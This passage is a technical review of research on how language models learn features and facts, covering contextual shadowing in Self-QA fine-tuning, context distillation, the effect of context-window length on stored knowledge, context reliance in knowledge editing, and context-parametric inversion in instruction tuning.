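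The outcome was also unpredictable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every passage and used neither feature. Repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier followed.

### What makes a cue easy for a language model

For a probe, a short calculation shows what makes a feature easy. Let **a** be the average change in the model's activations when a passage is in Spanish instead of English, and **b** the change when it contains code instead of prose. If the two changes simply add, the average for Spanish code differs from the average for English prose by **a** + **b**, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. Relative to the midpoint between the classes, Spanish prose lies at (**a** − **b**)/2. Its score is

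½(**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**) = ½(|**a**|² − |**b**|²)

because the cross terms cancel. A positive score puts the passage in the Spanish class. If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, the score is 2.5, so the probe follows language. The easier feature is the one that moves the average activations further, whatever its complexity.

The formula also explains why reversing the correlation made so little difference to probes. The reversal replaces **b** with −**b**, which has the same length. The formula is an approximation, since real features do not simply add, but the measured size of the activation change predicted probe strength well.

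Fine-tuning is different because it can change how the model processes a passage. A random string of eight characters barely affects an average over hundreds of tokens, yet such planted marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average would suggest. The researchers guess that the fine-tuned model learns to attend to the mark. A feature's strength under fine-tuning correlated at 0.85 with the size of its effect at the final token, just before the model answers, and at 0.63 with the size of its effect on the average over the passage.

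Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract it before fine-tuning and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. Underspecified data provide equal evidence for both features, so extractability should determine which one the model uses. The feature-strength results support this only in part. The rankings for probes and fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.63 and differed most on the planted marks and the safety-related features.

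A model's earlier training may make a feature easy to extract. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) hypothesises that a model encodes a text's language more strongly when language helps with prediction and is easy to recognise. Both conditions hold for ordinary text, where nearly every word reveals the language and limits what can come next. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that models represented some features more strongly than others even after learning to compute all of them. The strength depended on a feature's complexity, when it was learned and how often it appeared in the data. According to *Representation biases* (2025), training a network on the harder feature first narrowed the gap in strength between the harder and easier features but did not close it.

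"Simpler" can therefore mean that a rule is short, that a feature changes the activations a lot, that the model learned it early, or that the task is familiar. The final punctuation mark is simple only in the first sense, at least for GPT-3. It is less clear whether the fine-tuning ranking also applies to prompts. The feature-strength researchers tested 32 pairs in context and found a correlation of about 0.63 with the fine-tuning results, but the margins were about a sixth as large, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify passages from demonstrations.

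## The contextual shadowing experiment

When researchers set language against code, or a reviewer's opinion against punctuation, both features were in the passage the model had to classify. A language model's training text can also state the answer a few lines before the question. In a May 2025 study of how to teach a model new facts, Park, Zhang and Tanaka found a training method that worked well. When they placed the relevant fact at the start of each training example, the method almost entirely stopped working.

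### News that the models could not have known

Their dataset, New News, contains 75 short news items, nearly all invented, with 15 in each of five domains: mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards and events. One mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y. Other items report that an asteroid has closed the South Pole research stations, or that Puerto Rico has become the 51st US state.

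Each item has five questions with four options, which makes 375 questions. Many require the model to use the news instead of repeating it. For example, in one item a new 1,200-metre building in Saudi Arabia becomes the tallest in the world, and one question is whether a new 1,000-metre skyscraper would take the record. A model that still treats the 828-metre Burj Khalifa as the tallest will answer yes. Most questions include a tempting wrong option of this kind. Park and colleagues wrote almost everything by hand, because OpenAI's o1 and o3 models tended to produce vague news and questions that gave away their own answers.

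The experiment tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Alibaba had trained all six models to follow instructions. Each model had to write out its reasoning before choosing a letter. It answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

### Reading the news and training on it

The simplest way to supply the news is to put it in the prompt before the question, so that the model learns it in context. The news can also be stored in the weights, most simply by "naive" fine-tuning, which trains the model on exchanges where a user asks for more about a topic and the model replies with the news item. Park and colleagues used five wordings of the request and five of the reply.

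Models did far better with the news in the prompt than after naive fine-tuning. One coding item is about a new version of Git, a program for managing code, that has a merge strategy called "ai". When asked about this item after training on it, the 32-billion-parameter model answered that "ai" is not a valid strategy name in Git.

Naive fine-tuning also damaged the models if it went on too long, and their accuracy had almost always dropped to zero by the end of training. Guessing would give 25%, so these models had probably stopped producing answers in the required format, perhaps because they had learned to respond to everything with a news item. Park and colleagues therefore report each run's best checkpoint, including the original model as a candidate. This slightly inflates every method's score, because they chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions. Because the original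 model is a candidate, a method that teaches nothing scores about the same as that model, not zero.

The comparison is imperfect because a model can sometimes answer correctly without the news or incorrectly with it. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly chose the option that the dissolution of the European Union took many people by surprise, using prior knowledge that experts did not expect a dissolution. Given news that Japan Airlines was operating the first commercial supersonic jet since the Concorde, the same model named Japan Airlines as the operator of the first commercial supersonic jet ever.

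### Paraphrases, implications and Self-QA

Park and colleagues tried to close the gap by having each model generate its own training data while the news was in its context. They call this System-2 fine-tuning, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The table shows the three kinds of data alongside naive fine-tuning, with invented examples for addiplication.

| Training data | What the model learns to write | Example |
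|---|---|---|
| Naive | The news item | The addiplication of x and y is (x + y) × y. |
| Paraphrase | The news in other words | To find the addiplication of two numbers, add them and multiply the sum by the second. |
| Implication | A paragraph about what follows from the news | Because y appears twice, swapping the two numbers usually changes the result. |
| Self-QA | The answer to a question about the news | The addiplication of 3 and 4 is (3 + 4) × 4 = 28. |

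Self-QA takes two steps. The model first writes ten different questions with the news in its context. In a separate conversation, again with the news in context, it answers them, under instructions to reason carefully and to act as if it had known the news all along. The researchers then assemble the questions and answers into training conversations that leave out the news. They made 1,024 conversations for each news item and trained the model on the full set four times, calculating the loss only on the model's side of each conversation. They used LoRA, a common resource-saving method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

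Self-QA was consistently the best of the three methods. In the 14-billion-parameter model, implications also produced a large improvement, while paraphrases had almost no effect. A mathematics item very similar to addiplication defines the "fs-sum" of two numbers as x² + y. After Self-QA training, the 3-billion-parameter model could recall this definition without the news in its prompt, apply it to 5 and 3, and choose 28.

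The failure of paraphrases suggests that a model can learn many wordings of a fact without learning to use it. After training on paraphrases of a report that an AI system had become mayor of Helsinki, the 7-billion-parameter model still named a human politician, and even attributed its answer to the latest news. *Enhancing Knowledge Injection with Surrounding Backgrounds in Continual Training LLMs* tested models on six kinds of task, from direct recall to simulated scenarios, and similarly found that rewrites that add no new meaning led models only to memorise which words occur together.

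Self-QA also has the advantage that its training questions resemble the test questions. Park and colleagues found the two sets highly similar, though not identical. A model that has practised dozens of addiplications may do well on another partly because it has practised that kind of problem. This makes it harder to tell how much better Self-QA is than the other methods at storing facts in general. It does not affect the shadowing comparison, because both conditions use the same practice questions.

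Self-QA needed a reasonably capable model. Models with at least 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy for the same amount of computation, but the two smallest did not catch up even when Park and colleagues gave them as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter model. A strong model could learn from a weaker model's questions and answers and become more accurate than it. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-QA matched or beat putting the news in the prompt in some domains, including discoveries and events. On the Qwen models, it did worse than putting the news in the prompt outside mathematics and coding.

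### The same data with the news in front

Park and colleagues then repeated the training, but inserted the original news item before every conversation in the training data. The questions and answers stayed the same, so each example gave the model strictly more information. They tested the model as before, on questions without the news.

| Training text | Can the model read the answer in the text? | Result on questions without the news |
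|---|---|---|
| News item only (naive) | No questions to answer | Poor |
| Self-QA | No | Large improvement |
| News item, then Self-QA | Yes | Improvement almost entirely gone |

This is the contextual shadowing effect, and it appeared at every model size and for all three kinds of study material. The result for paraphrases adds little because paraphrases barely worked to begin with. The results for implications and Self-QA are more informative because both had produced real gains that the effect could reduce.

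The model states the news in its own reply at the start of the conversation, so the loss covers the news as well as the answers that follow. The training therefore still includes the equivalent of naive fine-tuning, which makes naive fine-tuning the right baseline for judging what the questions and answers added. The combined training worked about as badly as this baseline, so the questions and answers seem to have contributed almost nothing when the news came before them.

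The comparison also shows that a shadowed model lacks the usable knowledge that Self-QA would otherwise have stored in its weights. The model may well be able to recite the news sentence, which it has had thousands of chances to learn, but the test questions measure usable knowledge rather than recitation.

The drop could also come from a difference in layout between training and testing. With the news in front, the model is trained to answer only later in a conversation, but the test starts with a question. The model might have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it in the new setting, which would be context reliance. Testing it with the news present would not show whether this happened, because the model could then read the answer. A better control would put an unrelated news item before each set of questions during training, which would keep the layout but remove the answer. If the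 model then learned normally, the cause of the drop would be the information in the news rather than the layout. If it still failed to learn normally, the cause would be the layout.

### How the learning signal disappears

Park and colleagues attribute the effect to how predictable the answers become. If the news raises the probability of the right token from 0.02 to 0.98, as in the invented version of the Kaitlyn example, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.02 nats and the gradient on the token's logit shrinks 49-fold. Later steps do not make up for this, because the gradient shrinks further from its small starting value. Without the news, the gradient starts large and shrinks only as the model learns the fact.

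A simple calculation shows how this adds up. It treats the log-odds of the right token as the sum of two parts, one stored in the weights and one from reading the news. The stored part starts at −3.9, a probability of 0.02, and the news adds 7.8, raising the probability to 0.98. Each training step raises the stored part by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the current probability of the right token. The table gives the probability of the right token when the news is absent at test time.

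| Training steps | Trained without the news | Trained with the news in front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 6% |
| 4,000 | 99.7% | 16% |

Park and colleagues trained their models on about 4,000 conversations per news item, so the last row is closest in length to their training. In this calculation, shadowing slows learning enormously but does not stop it. A real model would probably store even less, because each step can also improve its ability to read the news, which makes the answer more predictable.

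The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, in which a gradient 49 times smaller produces a step 49 times smaller. Park and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, Adam would largely cancel the change. The explanation therefore requires other parts of the text to keep producing gradients of ordinary size, so that the gradient from the fact is small relative to them. The wording of the replies could produce such gradients, since the news determines the answer but not how a sentence begins or how long the reasoning runs.

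The account is an interpretation of the accuracy results, and Park and colleagues did not measure the gradients. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi later measured gradients in other experiments (*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, 2026) and found that relevant context during training shifts them away from the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts, and towards attention.

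The effect may not require the exact answer to be in the context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared ways of choosing the examples that accompany each training item. A model trained alongside similar examples did worse when the examples at test time were unlike the test item. This could mean that the similar examples had kept the model from learning the task in its weights, as shadowing would predict. As the paper acknowledges, it could also mean that the irrelevant examples distracted the model.

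### Writing with the news, training without it

Ordinary Self-QA avoids this problem by using the news to generate the training data, then removing the news before training. Researchers call this general technique context distillation. A "teacher" with the extra text in its context produces answers, and a "student" without that text learns to reproduce them. The teacher and the student can start as the same model.

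If q is the probability that the teacher gives to a token and p is the probability that the student gives to it, the loss for one prediction is

loss = −(sum over all tokens of q × log p)

and the gradient on a token's logit is p − q. With the news, the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.98. The student, without it, starts at 0.02. The gradient is then 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, almost as large as if someone had written the correct answer by hand. Self-QA trains on the teacher's written answers instead of its full set of probabilities, but over many answers the average gradient comes to the same thing.

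Shadowing can also be understood through the formula. If the student also has the news in its context, it is in nearly the same position as the teacher that wrote the answers, so p is close to q and there is almost nothing to learn. Suppose the model writes the right token in 98 of 100 answers and a wrong one in the other two. When the model trains on these answers with the news in its context, the gradient on the right token is −0.02 for each of the 98 and +0.98 for each of the two, and these add up to zero. In practice a small gradient remains, because Park and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.4, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens even more often than its probabilities imply, and because the training prompts differed from those used to write the answers.

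Removing the news from the training text is not enough, because the answers can still refer to it. Park and colleagues told the models not to mention the news, but the models did not always comply. Once, when asked which bacteria an invented virus destroys, the 7-billion-parameter model replied that the news provided did not specify them. Training on such an answer teaches the student to refer to a text it cannot see.

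Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, apply the technique beyond single facts, to help models that already follow instructions and reason well learn from documents written after their training ended. Ordinary training on such documents can make a model forget earlier skills. Their method, Distillation via Split Contexts, aims to add the knowledge while keeping those skills. Park and colleagues checked for similar forgetting with Self-QA, using standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores held steady, and the 14-billion-parameter model's scores fell slightly only on mathematics after training on the discoveries news.

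### The curse of overexposure

Park and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models with the news back in the prompt, where the models had done well before fine-tuning. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the events news made it worse at using that same news in context. They call this effect the "curse of overexposure".

Chan and colleagues saw something related when their fine-tuned model sometimes gave Kaitlyn's stored city even though the prompt named a different one. The weights and the prompt conflicted in that test, but here they agree, so the model should have been able to get the answer from either. Self-QA training is unlikely to have damaged the model across the board, since its scores on general tests stayed steady. A model that has seen a news item thousands of times may begin to respond to it in a fixed way and attend less to the question, but Park and colleagues did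 not establish the cause.

Together with shadowing, the result suggests that learning in context can impair learning in weights, and vice versa. Shadowing has broader support than overexposure, since it appeared at all six model sizes and with all three kinds of study material, whereas Park and colleagues illustrate overexposure with a single model and domain.

### Comparisons with animal learning and with the cow

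Shadowing resembles blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin reported in the late 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. The rats showed little fear of the light on its own, although rats without the earlier training on the noise did learn to fear it. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that accounts for this. The change in what an animal learns about a cue is a learning rate multiplied by (λ − V), where λ is the strength of the outcome and V is the combined prediction from all the cues present. If λ is 1 and the noise already predicts 0.98 of it, only 0.02 remains for the light to gain, the same remainder as 1 − p in the language model. The news corresponds to the noise, because the model could already read answers from its context before fine-tuning began, and the stored fact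 corresponds to the light. Park and colleagues do not draw this parallel, and took their inspiration from research on how the brain replays and consolidates memories.

The comparison with the cow on the beach is also not from the paper, and it holds only in part. In both cases, an easy cue is present throughout training and absent later, and the low training loss does not indicate what will happen when the cue is gone.

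The comparison with the cow classifier fails because the news is true and relevant. The shadowed model is right to rely on the news whenever it is available, so it has not learned a shortcut as the classifier has. The imaginary chess book with a red arrow on every best move is a closer match, because the arrows are always right and relying on them causes problems only in a game without them.

This difference affects how to fix the problem. Training a classifier on photographs of cows on sand teaches it not to rely on the ground to identify cows. The equivalent for a language model would be training examples in which the news contradicts the right answer, but these would teach the model to rely less on accurate information in its prompt. Context distillation avoids this because it removes the news during training without making it false.

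## Long documents and facts that are recalled only in context

Ordinary documents contain passages that make later passages easier to predict, as did the training conversations in the shadowing experiment. Training on long documents might therefore reduce what a model stores in its weights. The shadowing experiment left open whether a fact that a model fails to recall is missing from the weights or only hard to retrieve.

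### Longer windows in pretraining

A language model's context window is the most text it can process at once. During pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, a longer window lets the model use more of a document to predict each token. To test how this affects stored knowledge, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on long books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works. They trained each size with seven window lengths, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Every run used 10 billion tokens and the same number of steps.

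They then gave the models closed-book questions, which come without any reference text. Accuracy rose as the training window grew to about 2,048 tokens and fell with longer windows. Performance on a set of language-understanding tasks peaked at the same window length, while the models predicted ordinary text best after training with windows of about 8,192 tokens. All four model sizes showed the pattern.

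As a control, Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the long windows with unrelated 512-token pieces from different books. The loss on ordinary text then hardly changed with window length, so the rise and the fall both require distant text that helps with prediction, not just a longer window.

Another possible explanation for the decline is that models trained on long windows get little practice with short texts. The closed-book questions average 65 tokens. In a 512-token window, about 13% of predictions fall within the first 65 tokens, compared with 0.2% in a window of 32,768. The stitched windows do not rule this out, because no prediction in them has more than 511 tokens of relevant text. The best window also depended on the length of the test texts, and was 512 tokens for a collection whose examples average 28 tokens and 8,192 for one whose examples average 504. The decline may therefore come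 from both weaker storage and a mismatch between training and test lengths.

Some released models show a similar difference. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared long-window and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open model OLMo 3, and the long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons. Because these versions also differ in their later training, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of window length. The controlled runs do, but only for models of up to 750 million parameters.

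### Relevant and irrelevant text in fine-tuning

In a fine-tuning experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the amount of context fixed and varied its relevance. They used exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, and had a Gemini model write eight self-contained sentences supporting the answer to each. They call these sentences documents, although the eight together usually total fewer than 250 tokens. During training, eight sentences preceded each question. None, four or all of them came from the question's own subject, and the rest came from another subject.

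Training with eight irrelevant sentences is close to the control that the shadowing experiment lacked. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-14B, on new questions, averaged over the four subjects.

| Text before the test question | Before fine-tuning | 0 relevant in training | 4 relevant | 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 58.4% |
| Supports the right answer | 85.4% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
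| Supports a wrong answer | 36.9% | 43.0% | 30.2% | 28.5% |

Relevant text in training raised accuracy when the test supplied good evidence and lowered it when the evidence was missing or misleading. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, changed most. Going from zero to eight relevant sentences raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 73.8% when the test included supporting text, but lowered it from 28.6% to 23.2% with no text and from 25.6% to 8.9% with misleading text. The loss without text ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points across the five model sizes and was statistically significant for all but the 8-billion-parameter model.

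Uzunoglu and colleagues put eight irrelevant sentences before each test question to check whether a model that had always seen eight relevant ones did badly without them simply because the prompt looked unfamiliar. Even with the familiar layout, the 14-billion-parameter model trained on relevant text scored only 58.2%, against 65.7% for the one trained on irrelevant text.

They conclude that the models had stored less in their weights. This is plausible, but the test questions were new, so training had not given the models those answers to store. The 14-billion-parameter model also scored about five points lower than it had before fine-tuning, which a failure to learn cannot explain. The training must have damaged what the model knew or made the model less likely to use it, perhaps because it had learned to look for answers in the text. Contextual shadowing, by contrast, concerns facts that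 appeared in the training data and that the model did not know beforehand.

### The least a model has to store

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a model needs to keep in its weights. They treat the task as a random variable τ, because a training set could have described many possible worlds, and measure the task information in the weights W as

I(W; τ) = H(τ) − H(τ | W)

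where H(τ) is the uncertainty about the task and H(τ | W) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the weights. Suppose Kaitlyn, from the earlier example, is equally likely to live in any of eight cities. A model that always names the right city without help must hold log₂ 8 = 3 bits about her in its weights. If every question comes with a statement of where she lives, the model needs none.

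Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of task information in the weights that allows an average error of at most ρ with a context of k tokens. The theorem states that for any longer context of m tokens,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

A model with the longer context can ignore the additional text and behave exactly like the model with the shorter one, so it never needs to store more than that model does, and it may be able to store less.

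The theorem establishes that context can substitute for stored knowledge, but the evidence that it does so in practice comes from the experiments. The inequality holds even if the additional text is random noise, in which case the two sides are equal. It concerns the minimum that a model could store, whereas gradient descent may find a model that stores far more. The theorem also does not specify where the decline should begin, so it cannot predict the peak at 2,048 tokens.

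### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and are linked to stored facts. The gradient shift that Uzunoglu and colleagues measured is a fall in the ratio of feed-forward gradients to attention gradients. In fine-tuning, adding eight relevant sentences lowered the ratio in all 20 combinations of model and subject, and the difference was significant in 19. In pretraining, the ratio fell as the window grew.

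The baseline in the fine-tuning comparison had no added text, so some of the shift might come from giving the attention layers more text to process, whether or not that text is relevant.

To test whether it matters which layers are updated, they trained three smaller models on relevant text, changing only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers. The table shows the attention-only version's accuracy minus the feed-forward-only version's, in percentage points.

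| Model | No text | Supporting text | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Updating the attention layers made the models follow the supplied text more, whether or not it was right. This is better evidence than the gradient ratios, because the researchers controlled which layers changed. The evidence about stored knowledge is weaker, because the differences when no text is supplied are small, and only the one for the largest of the three models is significant.

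Relevant context does not always produce this dependence. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models (0.3 to 7.5 million parameters) on four artificial tasks, each with a varying number of demonstrations in the prompt. They compared demonstrations of the correct rule with demonstrations of a consistent but wrong one. For example, correct demonstrations of bitwise negation turn 0 into 1, while wrong ones leave it as 0. A model that has stored the rule should ignore the wrong demonstrations.

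Training with more demonstrations increased the harm from wrong demonstrations for operations on strings of bits and letters, but did not change it for digit-by-digit addition without carrying. For a Caesar cipher, which shifts every digit by the same amount, the harm changed only at the longest context. Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that models come to depend on demonstrations when these offer a simpler solution than learning the rule. They use the average size of the gradients as a proxy for simplicity, and it fell with more demonstrations only in the two tasks where dependence grew. But gradients also shrink whenever a model fits its examples quickly, so this measure may reflect the dependence instead of explaining it.

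### Stored facts that the question does not reach

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it when asked. Zisheng Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, a paper on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short passages containing several invented facts, such as one that places the Polish activist Marek Edelman in London. They then asked about each fact without showing the passage.

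The models recalled facts from the end of a passage much less well than facts from the beginning. Scores for word overlap with the right answer were up to 56.0% lower for late facts than for early ones. The decline appeared with three fine-tuning methods and on a second collection of passages.

Shadowing could produce the same decline, because the model has more text to predict from late in a passage. Zhou and colleagues tested a different explanation by putting the earlier part of the passage back before the question. This text did not contain the answer, so the model could not copy it. The probability of the right answer nearly recovered, even for late facts. The models therefore seem to have stored the facts but tied them to the text that came before. The table shows how this context reliance differs from a failure to learn.

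| State of the fact | Question alone | Question after the original text, with the answer left out | Question after text that contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Stored but tied to its surroundings | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Stored and freely available | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Only the middle test separates a missing fact from a context-bound one, but the earlier text can make an answer easier to guess. For example, one passage says that the actress Blanchette Brunoy was born in 1915 and then that her career began in the 1930s. A model that had never seen the passage might guess the decade from her year of birth. Testing an unedited model on the same text would show how much of the recovery comes from such guesses.

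This test would also help interpret the other experiments. Neither the shadowing experiment nor the exam experiment included training text with only the answer removed. The exam experiment's irrelevant sentences restored the layout of the prompt but could not cue recall of a particular fact.

Zhou and colleagues tried several simple remedies. Splitting each passage into separate sentences helped slightly with late facts but made recall of early ones much worse, perhaps because it was no longer clear whom a sentence beginning with "he" was about. Paraphrasing the passages lowered scores at every position, and training for 30 steps instead of 10 did not help. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, the decline was steeper in the larger models.

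### How one training step can tie a fact to its context

Zhou and colleagues support their account with a theorem about a simplified transformer. It covers a single training step in which almost all the attention goes to two earlier words, one relevant to the new fact and one that is only nearby. Suppose the training text says that Kaitlyn, a dentist, lives in Kingston, and the model already associates "Kaitlyn" with Toronto. "Kaitlyn" is the relevant word and "dentist" is the incidental one.

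The model combines the two words into a vector of length 1. If they receive equal attention, each contributes 1/√2, or about 0.71. A training step with a learning rate of 0.8 then adds 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57 to each word's score for Kingston. Let Kaitlyn's existing score for Toronto be 0.71. When the model later makes a prediction, it multiplies each word's score by that word's contribution and adds the results.

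| Words in the later prompt | Score for Kingston | Score for Toronto | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kaitlyn" and "dentist" | 0.71 × 0.57 + 0.71 × 0.57 = 0.80 | 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50 | Kingston |
| "Kaitlyn" alone | 1 × 0.57 = 0.57 | 1 × 0.71 = 0.71 | Toronto |

The step splits the new association between the two words. Without "dentist", Kingston loses half of its support and the old association with Toronto returns to full strength. The model has learned something about Kaitlyn, but not enough to change its answer when her name appears alone.

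The theorem assumes a particular range of learning rates and strengths for the old association. In the example, a second step of the same size would raise the score that "Kaitlyn" alone gives Kingston to 1.13, removing the failure. Ordinary training would include that step, because in a large vocabulary the right answer still has a tiny probability after the first step. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that further steps might strengthen or weaken the effect. The theorem therefore shows how context reliance can begin, but it does not explain why the decline persisted through 30 steps in their experiments.

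### The COIN remedy

Their own method, COIN (short for "context-independent"), trains a model to make the same prediction with a little context as with a lot. It minimises

loss = next-token loss + α × alignment loss + β × consistency loss

The alignment loss compares two predictions for every token in the passage, one based on all the text so far and the other on only the last few tokens, usually five or ten. The loss grows with the difference between the predicted probabilities, so minimizing it trains the model to recall the fact from the nearby words alone. The consistency loss discourages weight changes that would affect how the model processes general text. The parameters α and β weight the two losses.

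With ordinary fine-tuning, word-overlap scores fell by 41.8% from the first facts in a passage to the last. With COIN they fell by 22.9%, a 45.2% smaller drop, which the paper reports as a reduction in context reliance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some decline remained because a window of fixed length is too short for some facts.

The paper gives two figures for the overall improvement, 23.6% in the abstract and 25.6% in the introduction. Both are relative gains over the best competing method for Llama3-8B on the same set of passages. The 23.6% figure comes from a combined measure of word overlap, which rose from 36.0 to 44.5, and the 25.6% figure comes from precision alone, which rose from 31.5 to 39.6. The gain is about eight points on either measure. For a version of Llama3-8B without instruction training, the combined measure rose by only two points.

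Reduced context reliance also accounts for only part of that headline gain. On those passages, the alignment loss alone raised the combined measure from 36.0 to 39.2, and the consistency loss alone raised it to 40.7. On the main set of passages, where the questions were sentences to complete, the alignment loss alone raised the measure from 51.8 to 58.6, while the consistency loss made almost no difference.

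### Instruction tuning with and without context

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model to carry out users' requests, using training examples of which only some include reference text. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models on about 29,000 examples. One version was trained with relevant passages placed before the sentences of each response, and the other was trained on the same examples without the passages.

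The versions trained with context scored 5.5 points higher on average when the test questions came with reference text, but lower when they came without it. They also relied more visibly on the reference text. While writing an answer, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with context attended most to the reference text for 60.6% of tokens, compared with 23.6% for the other version.

Lee and colleagues also tested what the models had stored. They replaced the facts in the training data with false ones, to distinguish what a model learned in training from what it already knew. They then asked the models about these facts without any reference text. The model trained with context had learned fewer of the false facts and kept more of the original ones than the model trained without context.

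This experiment is closer to contextual shadowing than the exam experiment is, because it tested recall of facts from the training data. General damage to memory cannot be the whole explanation, since the model that learned less of the new information remembered more of the old. Context reliance remains possible, because Lee and colleagues did not test recall with the surrounding text restored and the answer removed.

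Accuracy also depends on which tokens count towards the loss. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues included only the response. When they also included the reference text, average accuracy with reference text fell from 61.5% to 55.9%, but accuracy without it was as good or better. They suggest that the model had to store the passages to predict them, instead of only learning to read them. In the shadowing experiment, however, including the news in the loss was not enough for questions that required the models to use it.

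Lee and colleagues also used the language models as the basis for vision-language models. The versions trained with context described images more accurately, and scored 18.1 points higher on average on one test that penalised invented details.

When a single model had to answer questions both with and without reference text, training it on an equal mix of the two kinds of example gave the best balance. Using two separate models, chosen by whether the question came with text, did slightly better, averaging 56.7% against 55.6%. This requires storing a second model or, in a lighter version that Lee and colleagues also tried, a second set of added weights.

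### When the weights are the easy cue

The opposite imbalance can also occur. If a model already knows the answer to a training question, it can reduce its loss without using the accompanying text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning can teach models to rely on what they already know instead of the text.

Goyal and colleagues measured how often a model followed its prompt when the prompt disagreed with what the model had learned in pretraining. One prompt suggested that the capital of France was Lyon. Another asked for a phrase ending in "heavy" and supplied its opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". Instruction tuning at first raised the rate at which Llama2-7B followed such prompts from about 30% to 60%. As training continued, the rate fell to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept rising. They call this rise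 and fall context-parametric inversion, where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's weights. They found it in three model families and three instruction datasets.

The fall on questions about capitals occurred even after all the examples that mentioned countries or their capitals were removed from the training data, so it probably was not caused only by training on the facts that the test prompts contradict. Most instruction examples contain no reference text to follow, but this does not seem to fully explain the fall either. It also occurred when Goyal and colleagues kept only the examples with such text, and even when they trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to every question appears word for word in the passage.

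The important difference between training examples was whether the model needed the passage to answer. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, the model has to read it to answer what instrument she played. If the passage is about Einstein, the model may be able to answer without it. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict each response without its passage and removed the 25% of examples that it predicted best. When they trained the model on the rest, its tendency to follow the prompt barely fell.

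The gradient formula explains why the fall comes late. Suppose, for illustration, that the right answer starts with a probability of 0.05 in the Emmy example and 0.60 in the Einstein example. The gradients on the right answers are then 0.95 and 0.40 in size, so the Emmy example has more influence, and the model learns to attend to the passage. Once the probabilities have risen to 0.95 and 0.85, the gradients are 0.05 and 0.15, so the Einstein example has more influence. If the model's memory of Einstein supports the answer more strongly than the passage does, attending to his name reduces the loss further, and attention moves back from the passage to the name.

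Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, including that all weights stay fixed except those that direct attention. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though they do not claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

In contextual shadowing, a model fails to store an answer because the prompt already contains it, while in context-parametric inversion, a model fails to rely on the prompt because it has already stored the answer. Both effects come from training examples in which the prompt and the model's stored knowledge agree, because the model can answer these correctly using whichever source is easier. The inversion also helps explain why supplying relevant text does not always make a model depend on it. The exam questions were difficult enough for the supporting sentences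 to be useful, but a passage about a famous person may add little to what the model already knows.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, connect the loss of context awareness to the chat template, the fixed format that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. The 2024 preprint reports that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on the user's text, and suggests that models therefore learn to give that text less weight. Adding a special marker to the examples that do depend on it taught models to attend more to the user's text when the marker was present.

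Other remedies reduced accuracy elsewhere or worked only on some tasks. Goyal and colleagues added examples in which the passage contradicts a well-known fact and the right answer follows the passage. For Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, this helped with altered biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not with altered quotations. Accuracy on SQuAD, where passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that control attention helped with invented world events but not with biographies or quotations.

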